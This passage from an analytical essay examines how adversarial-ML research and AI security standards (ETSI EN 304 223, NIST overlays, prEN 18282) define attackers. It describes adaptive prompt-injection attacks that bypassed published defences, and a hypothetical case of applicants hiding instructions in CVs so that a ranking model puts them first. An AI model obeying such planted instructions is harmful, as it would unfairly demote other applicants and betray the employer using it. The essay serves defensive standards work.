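They also object to measuring the effort of an attack by its number of queries. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is paid by the hour might prefer the method with more queries. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars,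 and none measured human effort. The Common Criteria score both time and expertise, which a limit on queries doesn't measure.

Two further papers support parts of this criticism. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examines reports of success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds that such attacks do less well against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes researchers made in measuring them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that monitor networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see these systems' weights or send them trial queries, and changing one feature of network traffic often forces changes to others. The paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little in this field to justify their drawbacks.

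### When a white-box test covers weaker attackers

If no picture within *ε* fools a model, no attacker who keeps to that limit can succeed, whatever they know. Researchers who use white-box tests therefore have a strong reply to the complaint that real attackers can't see the weights. Carlini and colleagues accordingly hold that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says white-box testing became the most common kind because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

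Passing a white-box test shows robustness to a weaker attacker only if that attacker has the same goal and obeys the same limit. A model that passes at 8/255 may still fail against someone who uses a sticker, even if that person knows nothing about gradients, because a sticker can change pixels by more than 8/255.

The tester must also have found the worst picture, or something close to it, which is harder to establish. The 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, because a better attack could push it lower. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the pictures that fool the model, so gradient attacks fail and the defence looks strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, traced the apparent strength of seven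 to this effect, and circumvented those seven.

Carlini and colleagues list ways to detect a faulty test. Black-box attacks should do worse than white-box ones, so if they do better, the white-box test was faulty. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when *ε* is large enough, and doubling the number of steps shouldn't make the attack more successful. Mądry and colleagues' results pass the first check, because attackers who worked on a copy of the model did worse than the one who had the model itself.

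Passing a sound white-box test also covers weaker attackers, but failing it doesn't show that an outsider would succeed. A certifier who required every product to pass would therefore reject some that are secure enough behind a restricted interface. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues, however, see no justification for testing against attackers who are unaware of the defence.

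A standard can reconcile these positions by treating access and knowledge separately. A company can control access to its weights, and an assessor can check those controls, so a standard can reasonably assume that attackers lack the weights if the product keeps them private and isn't built on a public model. Nobody can check what attackers have learned about a defence's design, so the standard should follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume they know it. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by sending queries. A random number drawn afresh for each input qualifies, unlike a fixed one added to every output.

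### Language models have no ε

Text has no equivalent of the image limit that lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps. A limit on the number of changed words wouldn't separate harmless inputs from attacks, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page usually writes them from scratch, so there is no original text to count changes from.

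Gradients are also less useful for language models. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on these models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on the text. One well-known gradient attack takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to write a suffix of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A tester with the weights can't count on finding the worst input and may do worse than a person typing into a chat window, so the argument for white-box tests is much weaker for language models.

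Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 published defences support this. The defences were of four types: special instructions to the model, extra training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand to make sure that the attack hadn't merely fooled the automatic scoring.

None of the four types of defense withstood the adaptive attacks. A model with extra training let through 2% of a fixed set of prompt injections but 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive injections, and the best let through 71%. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants succeeded in all of them. One person with average skills would presumably have done less well than the 500 contestants together, so their result applies to an attacker with very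 large resources.

Tests of one of the defences give a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. This defence runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt, supposedly without the attacker's knowledge. An automated attacker that knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from repeated attempts with feedback. A standard that assumed the attacker knew nothing about the defence but allowed unlimited attempts would still set a demanding test.

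Nasr and colleagues accept that the filters can be an inexpensive way to stop unsophisticated attackers, but they object to the claim that the filters are robust. They hold that experiments can never prove a defence secure, and that researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail. A certifier needs to know how hard the tester tried, so the attack budget matters more here than it does for images, where *ε* partly limits the attacker.

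For robots and other machines that act in the physical world, a standard would also have to limit how close the attacker can get and how long they can keep their access. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that their attackers differ in both respects.

### How standards documents took over the research attacker

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) adopts the attacker model used in research almost unchanged. It is a technical report, so it offers methods but sets no requirements. Its central table sorts 20 methods for producing adversarial examples by what the attacker knows. Twelve need full knowledge of the model, and the other eight need none. For each, the table lists the computing effort, the query efficiency, the distance measures the method supports, and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives.

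Sorting by the attacker's knowledge is useful because a laboratory that knows its attacker lacks the weights can turn directly to the eight methods. But the report covers only the two extremes, with no category for an attacker who knows the defence but not the weights, or one who has the public model the developer built the product from.

ETSI also grades the "quality" of each method's examples, largely by how close they stay to the original picture, reasoning that a person or a filter is less likely to notice a small change. Gilmer and colleagues disputed this assumption. But one method on the list, rotating and shifting the picture, has no distance limit.

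The report is too imprecise to use as a source of attack budgets. Its table rates the query efficiency of Square Attack, a black-box method, as low, while the text rates it as high, and neither gives a number of queries. The report also sets no pass mark. Testers may stop when a robustness measure reaches a goal, which must be set before testing, but the report doesn't specify who sets it or how to choose *ε*.

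Its advice on reusing attacks carries a larger risk. Adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were made for, and ETSI concludes that building a database of them is justifiable. A shared database would make tests easier to run and repeat, but it would be a fixed set of attacks, and the 2017 results show that such a set can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Pictures prepared on an ordinary model left the defended model with 86.0% accuracy, barely below its normal 87.3%, while a direct attack cut it to 45.8%. ETSI does warn that developers must not design a system to recognise the test examples and behave differently for them, but the defended model in 2017 scored well without doing this.

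The report cites the guide by Carlini and colleagues only for a remark about how hard one attack is to tune. It omits their main demand, that the tester design attacks around the particular defence. That demand is awkward for any standards body because a conformity assessment usually consists of checking items. Carlini and colleagues provide a long checklist but warn readers not to follow it blindly, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item. A standard could address this by adding requirements for the testers' skill and time, as the biometric injection draft does with its minimum number of days.

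ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 international standard on the robustness of neural networks, instead covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of trial attacks. A successful proof removes the doubt about whether the tester searched hard enough, so it meets the second condition for covering weaker attackers. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where possible, but noted that most methods worked only for networks designed with proof in mind, and that checking even a modest network could take too much computation. The proofs also generally apply to a specific set of inputs. If a laboratory proved that no change up to *ε* alters the model's answer on any of 10,000 test pictures, a buyer would still have no guarantee for a new picture, or for one with a sticker on it.

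## The ETSI baseline standard and NIST guidance: requirements organised by attack

A robustness test can define the attacker with a number such as *ε* because it covers one model and one kind of attack. A general security standard for AI has to cover everything from a shop's chatbot to a bank's fraud detector, as well as the staff, data and suppliers behind them. ETSI in Europe and NIST in the United States have organised their general documents around types of attack, such as poisoning a model's training data, but neither has stated how capable an attacker a system must withstand.

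ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, began as a British government code. The *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out the plan to submit the code and its implementation guide to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It doesn't seem to give firms any advantage under EU law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with it, and standards bodies are preparing a separate draft, prEN 18282, for the EU's AI Act.

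### Looking for the attacker in EN 304 223

The standard has 13 principles, which run from staff training and design to the disposal of old models, and each contains numbered provisions. In ETSI's documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a firm can disregard a "should" and still claim conformity. These are the provisions that come closest to describing an attacker:

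| Provision | Wording | What it asks for | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | shall | Design systems to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Not described |
| 5.1.3-1 | shall | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Not described |
| 5.1.3-1 | should | Cover AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Types of attack only |
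| 5.1.3-1.3 | shall | Choose controls by considerations that include cost, in line with corporate risk tolerance | Left to the firm |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | shall | Give confidential training data and model weights "proportionate protections" | Not described |
| 5.2.2-2 | shall | Limit attacks through an interface offered to customers, for instance by capping the rate of requests | Someone with access to the interface |
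| 5.2.4-1.2 | shall | Release cryptographic hashes of model components that others receive | Someone who can swap a file |
| 5.2.5-1 | shall | Test every released system as part of a security assessment | Not described |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Not described |
| 5.2.5-4 | should | Check that outputs don't let people reverse-engineer the model or its training data | The system's operators and users |

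In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Model inversion means reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's answers, and membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in that data. ETSI defines data poisoning and model inversion, and defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. All these definitions describe what an attacker does, but none covers the attacker's skill, time or money. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection, through a document or web page, among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no provision names it.

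Some provisions imply an attacker without describing one. Comparing a downloaded model's hash with the published one detects a replaced file, unless the attacker can also replace the published hash or tampered with the model before the developer computed the hash. The provision on customer interfaces goes a little further, because it mentions an attacker who sends many requests to reverse-engineer a model or poison it. It doesn't specify a number of requests, though, and a cap of 100 a day would stop attackers that a cap of 100,000 would let through.

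Provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding adversarial attacks, is the most demanding if read literally. Nobody could meet it on that reading, since neither the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked nor the models in CAISI's competition withstood every attack. The reader therefore has to limit the requirement, and the standard offers only the firm's own threat analysis and risk tolerance as a basis for doing so. Provision 5.1.3-4 adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a firm applies, so a successful attack does not prove that the firm broke the rules.

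### Two firms that could both claim conformity

Suppose two firms sell software that uses a model to rank job applications. An applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for the model to rank them first, perhaps in white text on a white background. Firm A assumes that applicants will copy such tricks from the internet. Firm B assumes that a business selling doctored CVs will buy an account with the product and reword the hidden text until it works.

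| Provision | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats (5.1.3-1) | Lists hidden instructions, poisoning, inversion and membership inference | Lists the same four attacks |
| Choose controls (5.1.3-1.3) | A filter for known phrases, because anything more costs too much | A filter, a second model that checks each ranking, and limits on trial accounts |
| Test before release (5.2.5-1) | Staff run 50 published attacks in an afternoon | Outside specialists spend 30 days designing new attacks |
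| Withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) | None of the 50 succeeds | The specialists succeed less often than a limit set in advance |

Both firms have listed the same attacks in their threat analyses, chosen controls that suit their budgets, and tested the product. Firm A did not use independent testers, but these were only recommended. Firm B's specialists might still get through Firm A's filter most of the time, as CAISI's staff did with the model they were testing once they had designed attacks for it.

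An assessor who distrusted Firm A's filter could cite the word "withstand", try some new attacks, and might reject the claim if they worked. But the assessor would then have defined the attacker, and Firm A could reply that it had applied controls in line with its risk tolerance, as the standard requires. A second assessor could accept that reply. The first assessor could also reasonably argue that Firm A's threat analysis was too thin to count as one, but the standard has no measure of how thorough the analysis must be.

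Provision 5.1.3-2 works against the more careful firm. It requires developers to tell a system's operators about any threat they have identified but can't resolve, and operators to tell the users. If Firm B finds that a determined seller of doctored CVs still sometimes gets through, it has to disclose this. Firm A never considered such a seller, so it has nothing to disclose, and a customer who compares the two firms' documents may well prefer Firm A.

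### The missing assessment document

ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformity with the standard. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, described it as still in development in its January 2026 article *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The document could fill much of the gap, for example by setting a minimum number of days for testing or by requiring testers to design attacks around the product.

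It could not do so through EN 304 223 alone. The standard lists TS 104 216 among its informative references, which a firm doesn't have to follow to conform. Firm A can therefore declare conformity without the assessment document unless a certification scheme or a customer's contract makes it compulsory.

The guide ETSI has already published, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), doesn't explain how an assessor can verify that a firm has met the provisions either. It was written for the earlier version of the standard and goes through the provisions one by one with examples. For the provision on withstanding attacks, it recommends threat modelling, standard controls, and a test case for each control to show that it works. This is sensible engineering, but it means the tests depend on which threats the firm thought of.

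The guide does encourage firms to test against a stronger attacker than Firm A's. For a chatbot, it suggests hiring accredited outside testers and adding indirect prompt injection through uploaded PDFs to the annual penetration test. For a company that offers a large language model to others, it suggests red-teaming by a reputable outside team, whose specialists play the attacker. A purchaser could copy these examples into a contract, but they do not specify a number of days or attempts, and the guide says firms may use other solutions instead.

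ETSI had material for a more exact approach in two documents that EN 304 223 does not refer to. *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) sorts attacks on AI by whether the attacker wants a model to do something wrong, learn something wrong or reveal information, and it links these aims to the attacker's access. For example, an attacker who wants a wrong answer controls the input but not the model, while one who wants the model to learn the wrong thing controls its data or the model itself. The ontology builds on TS 102 165-1, an older ETSI method for analysing threats, which rates attacks on the same five factors as the Common Criteria.

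### Why a baseline might leave the attacker open

The best argument for ETSI's approach is the variety of organisations that have to use the standard. ETSI (2026) presents it as a baseline for vendors, integrators and operators across diverse sectors. The guide's examples include a small retailer with a shopping assistant, a hospital, a local council that handles planning applications, a mid-sized company that detects fraud, and a rural development organisation that advises farmers on pests. A criminal gang has much more reason to study the fraud detector than the pest adviser. If the standard assumed an attacker as capable as the gang, the rural organisation would either pay for defences it didn't need or ignore the standard. But the fraud company could advertise an almost meaningless certificate if the standard assumed only a casual amateur.

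The same software can also need different protection depending on how it is used. ETSI's guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot that a company uses in recruitment, and as a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. These ratings probably depend on the unstated assumption that outsiders write CVs and only employees write internal documents. The low rating would be wrong for a company whose internal files include suppliers' emails, since a supplier, or someone impersonating one, could plant an instruction there.

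A baseline can also do a lot of good without specifying an attacker. Many of the provisions are routine: keeping an inventory of models and data, recording where training data came from, logging changes to the system prompt, publishing a way to report vulnerabilities, and having a recovery plan. These help against almost any attacker, and often against accidents too. A small firm that had done none of this would be much safer after following the standard. For such firms, AI Standards Hub, a British information service on AI standards, is right to see value in a consensus baseline that organisations can adopt consistently.

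Firms and their customers would be wrong to treat conformity as evidence that a system resists attack. Conformity shows only that the firm has gone through certain steps, and the standard warns that some risk remains. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, went further in ETSI's announcement, saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design.

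The variety of firms is a good reason not to impose one attacker on all of them, but it doesn't explain why a firm shouldn't have to write down the attacker it chose. IEC 62443 applies to equally varied owners and has them pick one from a scale. ETSI could have required the same of the rural organisation, which would have added perhaps a page of paperwork. EN 304 223 already makes firms document the security risks and planned mitigations when they decide whether to build an AI system, so a sentence on the assumed attacker would fit there easily.

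### What NIST's catalogue of attacks can and cannot settle

EN 304 223 refers readers to an earlier edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks on AI. The 2025 edition (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker's goal may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its answers, or extract private information about its data or the model. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, where someone gets round the restrictions on what the system will produce. Attackers' capabilities include controlling the training data, controlling the model, and sending queries. Attackers on generative systems may also control resources that the model reads while running, such as web pages. An attacker's knowledge of the system may be white-box, black-box or grey-box.

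These categories are precise enough to show gaps in a threat analysis. For instance, a firm that had considered only attackers who send queries would find that it had overlooked those who control a document. The categories also let two laboratories describe an attack in the same words. Each attack has its own identifier, so a control or test can refer to data poisoning or membership inference without redefining it.

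But the categories sort attackers by kind and don't measure their resources. The seller of doctored CVs and the applicant who copies a trick from the internet have the same goal and means of access, and neither has seen the model's weights. The catalogue can record that the seller can also send queries, but not how many, how much time the seller has, or whether the seller is a hobbyist or a team of experts. It would classify both CAISI's public attacks and its far more successful tailored ones as indirect prompt injection.

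For the same reason, a standard can't turn the catalogue into a requirement just by citing it. Nobody could meet a rule requiring resistance to every attack listed, and Firm A could comply with a rule requiring firms to "consider" every attack by lengthening its list. Someone has to decide how much effort each kind of attacker will spend on a particular system. That depends on the system's purpose, which Vassilev and colleagues could not know. They aimed to provide a common vocabulary, so it would be unfair to blame them for the missing levels.

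### NIST's overlays: controls matched to attacks

NIST has begun to turn the catalogue into more specific advice by preparing overlays for several uses of AI, including AI agents and generative AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large collection of security and privacy controls for organisations' computer systems, with advice for a particular kind of system. SP 800-53 is also the basis of the SL5 draft for protecting model weights.

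In October 2026, NIST renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change follows a September 29 executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old wording, according to the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project still covers ordinary predictive models and chatbots.

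The most detailed text so far is NIST (2026), an annotated outline for a workshop, which covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. In one of its two example uses, a model predicts from sensor readings when machines will fail. In the other, a model predicts from candidates' CVs who will succeed, much like the products of Firms A and B. NIST's staff match each attack in the catalogue to controls in SP 800-53, identify the controls that an organisation should already have, and then adapt the controls to the example uses.

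NIST assumes that the AI system has a "moderate impact" and that the organisation already has the standard controls for that grade. The grade comes from a federal standard that sorts systems by the harm a security failure would do: limited for low impact, serious for moderate, and severe or catastrophic for high. It measures what the defender stands to lose. Greater losses often attract stronger attackers, but not always. A CV scanner at a furniture maker and one at a firm that builds submarines might both have moderate impact, but a foreign intelligence service that wants to get an agent hired would be interested only in the second. NIST plans to revisit the assumption after feedback, but it has asked for comments on which controls to take for granted, not on which attacker to assume.

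### The entry on threat modelling

The obvious place to describe an attacker is the entry for SA-11(02), the control on threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by developers. This control isn't part of the moderate set, so the overlay would add it for AI systems, which is an improvement. In the outline, developers keep their understanding of threats up to date from development to deployment, and track vulnerabilities in the model, the data sets and the tools. NIST assumes that the methods are the same whether the organisation builds the system or buys it from a vendor. The entry lists four identifiers from the catalogue, for data poisoning, evasion (misleading a finished model with altered inputs), supply-chain attacks in general, and the poisoning of a model somewhere in its supply chain.

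It doesn't state how capable those attackers are, and neither does any other part of the outline, even though the underlying control has blanks for this purpose. In SP 800-53, the organisation fills in which "known or assumed threats" the developer must take into account, and how broad and deep the analysis must be. An overlay can recommend how to fill in such blanks. The outline does so for vulnerability scanning, recommending a scan at deployment, after significant changes, and at intervals that depend on risk. For SA-11(02), it offers only discussion and leaves the blanks to each organisation.

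NIST could fill them using the scales in SP 800-30, its general guide to risk assessment. Since 2012, the guide has included scales for adversaries' capability, their intent and how closely they target an organisation, each running from very low to very high. The levels are loosely described, so two assessors could disagree about them, as they could about IEC 62443's "moderate" resources. Still, a developer would learn more from "assume an adversary of moderate capability who targets this organisation" than from four identifiers.

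Other entries in NIST's outline assume attackers of different strengths. In the entry on quality metrics, NIST suggests measuring a model's resilience against "known attack types" and expects organisations not to deploy a model that falls short of the metrics they have set. That test would suit an attacker who only repeats known attacks. Two other entries describe an attacker who learns. The one on detecting unauthorised commands describes someone who uses the responses to failed commands to refine the attack, and the one on preventing data theft quotes the catalogue's remark that attackers who know more can extract more. An organisation could follow all three entries and test its model only against attackers who repeat known attacks, while its monitoring staff looked out for attackers who learn.

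The outline is an early draft with a sample of the planned controls, so some of this may change. NIST lists two controls on penetration testing among those it may add, and the version for developers in SP 800-53 has blanks for how thorough the testing should be. A later draft could use those blanks to specify the testers' time and skill without changing the control itself.

That draft is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for both the introductory volume (IR 8605) and the volume on predictive AI (IR 8605A) to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026, the project's page still listed nothing later than the outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

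Even the final overlays may not require organisations to use a particular attacker model. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. A firm could adopt the controls on access and logging, leave out threat modelling, and still truthfully tell customers that it used NIST's overlay.

### ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090, a guidance document on security threats to AI systems, takes a similar approach. It became a draft international standard in 2025. Its published scope is to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats throughout a system's life, and to describe how to detect and reduce those threats. The scope does not mention grading attackers by skill or resources. The document contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a laboratory could not certify a product against it as it can against the Common Criteria.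 It may help Firm A notice an attack it had missed, but Firm A would still have to decide how much effort to assume the attacker will make.

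## The EU AI Act and the draft standard prEN 18282

Firms A and B, which sell software for ranking job applications, can mostly choose whether to follow ETSI's standard or NIST's overlays, but the EU's AI Act will give them less choice. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, along with AI for uses such as credit scoring and border control. Article 15(5) makes cybersecurity a legal duty for high-risk systems. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to help firms meet that duty.

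### Who counts as an attacker under Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 15.5*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must address data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws, and model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training.

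This covers the attacker's goal and hints at their access, but it leaves out skill, time, money and number of attempts. Only the word "appropriate" limits the duty. Without it, the first requirement would cover a foreign intelligence service as well as a job applicant, and probably could not be met by any provider, meaning the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the strength and appropriateness of a system's protections among the points that need a contextual assessment instead of a yes or no. It also gives fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

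The Act doesn't define "unauthorised third party" either. Five people might tamper with the CV-ranking software:

| Person | A third party? | Unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal who breaks in and alters the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant who hides an instruction in a CV | Yes | May send a CV, but not steer the ranking |
| Supplier who plants a hidden fault in a ready-made model | Yes | May supply the model, but not sabotage it |
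| Recruiter who manipulates the software to favour a friend | Doubtful, since the recruiter works for the customer | May use the software, but not rig it |
| Engineer at the provider who corrupts the training data | Probably not | May change the data, but not corrupt it |

If "unauthorised" means lacking permission to use the system, only the criminal clearly qualifies, but if it means lacking permission to change how the system behaves, all five do. The second reading fits Article 15(5) better, because inputs designed to cause mistakes often come from people who are allowed to submit inputs. Under that reading, the article would cover ordinary users who attack a system, at least if they don't work for the provider or its customer.

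Insiders are harder to include, since an employee of the provider is not a third party in any usual sense. But the list of attacks doesn't depend on who carries them out, so an assessor could still expect protection against an engineer who poisons the data.

Recital 76, an introductory passage of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious" third parties, whereas Article 15(5) refers to unauthorised ones. An applicant who copies a trick as a joke has no permission to alter the ranking but may not be malicious. The recital also covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". Extracting training data through the model's answers alters nothing, so Article 15(5) covers it only because the paragraph later mentions confidentiality attacks.

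### From circumstances to documentation

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of May 2026, sets out a procedure for the provider. The free sample contains the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, and the German standards body DIN sells the full text from €149.80. Only the titles of clauses 5 to 12, which contain the requirements, are public. Applied to the CV-ranking software, they suggest this order:

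1. Describe how and where customers use the software, and list its assets, such as the model and the CVs that trained it (clause 6).
2. Identify weaknesses specific to AI, such as the model's tendency to obey text inside a CV (clause 7).
3. Identify threats that could exploit them, such as applicants who hide instructions (clause 8).
4. Decide which risks are relevant and which to accept (clause 9).
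5. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks (clause 10).
6. Test the system (clause 11).
7. Document the circumstances, weaknesses, threats, risks, measures and tests (clause 12).

The attacker affects nearly every step, but only one heading mentions attackers: 11.5.4, "Attacker knowledge assumptions". It is in the part on adversarial testing, which comes after the provider has chosen its measures. The provider may have to describe attackers earlier, under threats, but no heading shows this. The draft defines "attack" but has no entry under "attacker", "adversary" or "insider".

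The draft's definition of risk also depends on an attacker it doesn't describe. It combines the size of a loss with the probability of an incident, and the provider can't estimate that probability without assuming who will attack and how well. Firm A could decide that professional sellers of doctored CVs are rare, give the risk a low probability, and accept it without finding out whether such a seller would succeed. Under Common Criteria, by contrast, an evaluator who finds a feasible attack can't dismiss it on the grounds that few people are likely to try it.

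The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so it largely excludes attackers who break into a server or steal an administrator's password. It has no normative references (documents a firm must follow to conform), so it doesn't specify which attacker the servers should withstand. A real attacker might steal the password and then poison the data. The heading "Composite and red-team testing" suggests that the drafters considered such combinations.

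### A narrow adversarial example

Article 15(5) describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, whatever those inputs look like. The draft defines them more narrowly, as inputs with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that cause significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is artificial noise that misleads an image recognition system. The draft assumes the same attacker as research on image classifiers, but it gives no measure of "small", which that research specifies as a bound *ε* on the size of the perturbation.

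According to a note, adversarial attacks rely on such examples. A provider who took the definitions literally could therefore test only small changes and leave out attacks such as a large sticker on a road sign. The sticker would still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. However, while the heading for measures includes both adversarial attacks and model evasion, the heading for tests mentions only adversarial testing. The full text may close this gap, but the definition would be safer if it followed the Act's wording.

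The draft is more useful on prompt injection. It defines indirect prompt injection separately from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker includes the instructions in their own input to the system. The two attacks require different access, which affects the test. A tester playing an applicant may submit CVs but shouldn't type into the recruiter's chat window, while a tester playing a dishonest recruiter may. The separate definitions improve on EN 304 223, but they don't cover the attacker's skill, knowledge of the filter or number of attempts.

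The draft's definition of data poisoning covers data that a system retrieves while running. If an attacker plants an instruction in a company's document library, one laboratory might class it as data poisoning and another as indirect prompt injection. The draft has a heading for poisoning tests but none for prompt injection tests, so the label might determine which test the system faces.

Threats to generative AI also get little space. In DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a contents list for the German edition, the clause on these threats begins and ends on a page it shares with parts of other clauses. The clauses on the other attacks have separate subheadings for prevention, detection, response and so on, and most run to two or three pages. The project's origins may partly explain this. According to the work proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the drafters started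 from a version of the Commission's request dated May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and from the Act's list of attacks, which doesn't name prompt injection.

### Objective criteria and a flexible principle

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Suppose Firm A's goal is that hidden instructions rarely change a ranking, and its criterion is that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. A laboratory can't apply this criterion without knowing who makes the attempts, even though it looks objective.

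Clause 11.5.4 could fix what the tester knows about the model and its defences, and clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", could set the pass mark. A pass mark means little without assumptions about the attacker, as the 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues showed. Both clauses must be short, judging by DIN's contents list, where five other headings start on the same page as the acceptance criteria. Clause 11.9 has room for a single limit, such as FIDO's 7%, which takes only a sentence, but not for separate limits for every kind of attack and product. It more probably tells providers to set and justify their own criteria.

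Like IEC 62443's lists of controls, criteria of that kind can be objective in the weaker sense that two assessors can agree on whether a provider wrote down its assumptions, ran a test and recorded the result. Their agreement doesn't show whether the software resists a capable attacker.

The draft's third principle loosens the procedure further. Because AI security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system, a provider may use alternative measures where specific techniques "are not reasonably attainable", provided it justifies them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because a standard that prescribed a particular defence could force firms to install something that barely works. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke published defences that had looked strong.

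Products can still be compared when a standard allows alternative measures. The Common Criteria let a developer protect a smart card however it likes, because laboratories judge every design by the effort needed to break it. Principle 3 doesn't require an alternative to withstand the same attacker as the technique it replaces, and it doesn't specify whether "attainable" means technically possible or affordable for a particular firm. Firm A could therefore argue that a second model to check each ranking costs too much, justify its phrase filter in a few paragraphs, and claim to follow the same standard as Firm B.

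Customers would have difficulty telling the two apart. The technical documentation is mainly for the authorities. Article 13 of the Act does require the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but no scale exists for that level. Firm A could truthfully write that it had tested against known prompt injection attacks, and Firm B that it had tested against adaptive ones, but this would help only buyers who already knew the difference.

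### Should the provider choose the attacker?

The Act requires security measures to suit the circumstances and risks, so drafters have a legal reason to let each provider define the attacker in its own risk assessment. High-risk systems include software that marks exams, parts of medical devices and tools that the police use to recognise faces. A student who wants a better mark has little in common with a gang that wants to mislead the police, and each provider probably knows more than a committee about who would gain from manipulating its product. Providers can also update an assessment within days of learning about a new attack, whereas the cybersecurity standard is still a draft more than three years after the Commission requested it in May 2023.

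But variety among systems is a weaker argument here than it was for ETSI's baseline, because the Act has already set aside most systems whose failure would do little harm. The provider also pays for the defences, and for recruitment software it does the conformity assessment itself under Article 43. This resembles the conflict of interest that GAO saw at the NRC, except that the NRC's commissioners were public officials who had to record their votes.

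The losses also often fall on someone else. If a hidden instruction moves one applicant to the top of the ranking, it harms the applicants pushed down, who have no part in Firm A's risk assessment. The draft's introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to "harm to an organization". A provider who relied on that note could rate the harm to other applicants as minor.

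The legal effect of a harmonised standard also strengthens the case against letting the provider alone choose the attacker. If the EU cites the standard, an authority that thought Firm A had assumed too weak an attacker would have to overcome the presumption of conformity, and the public part of the draft contains no reference attacker to support its objection. It makes sense to let the provider propose the attacker because it knows its product, but an assessor needs an external benchmark to reject a bad proposal.

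### The timetable and the state of the draft

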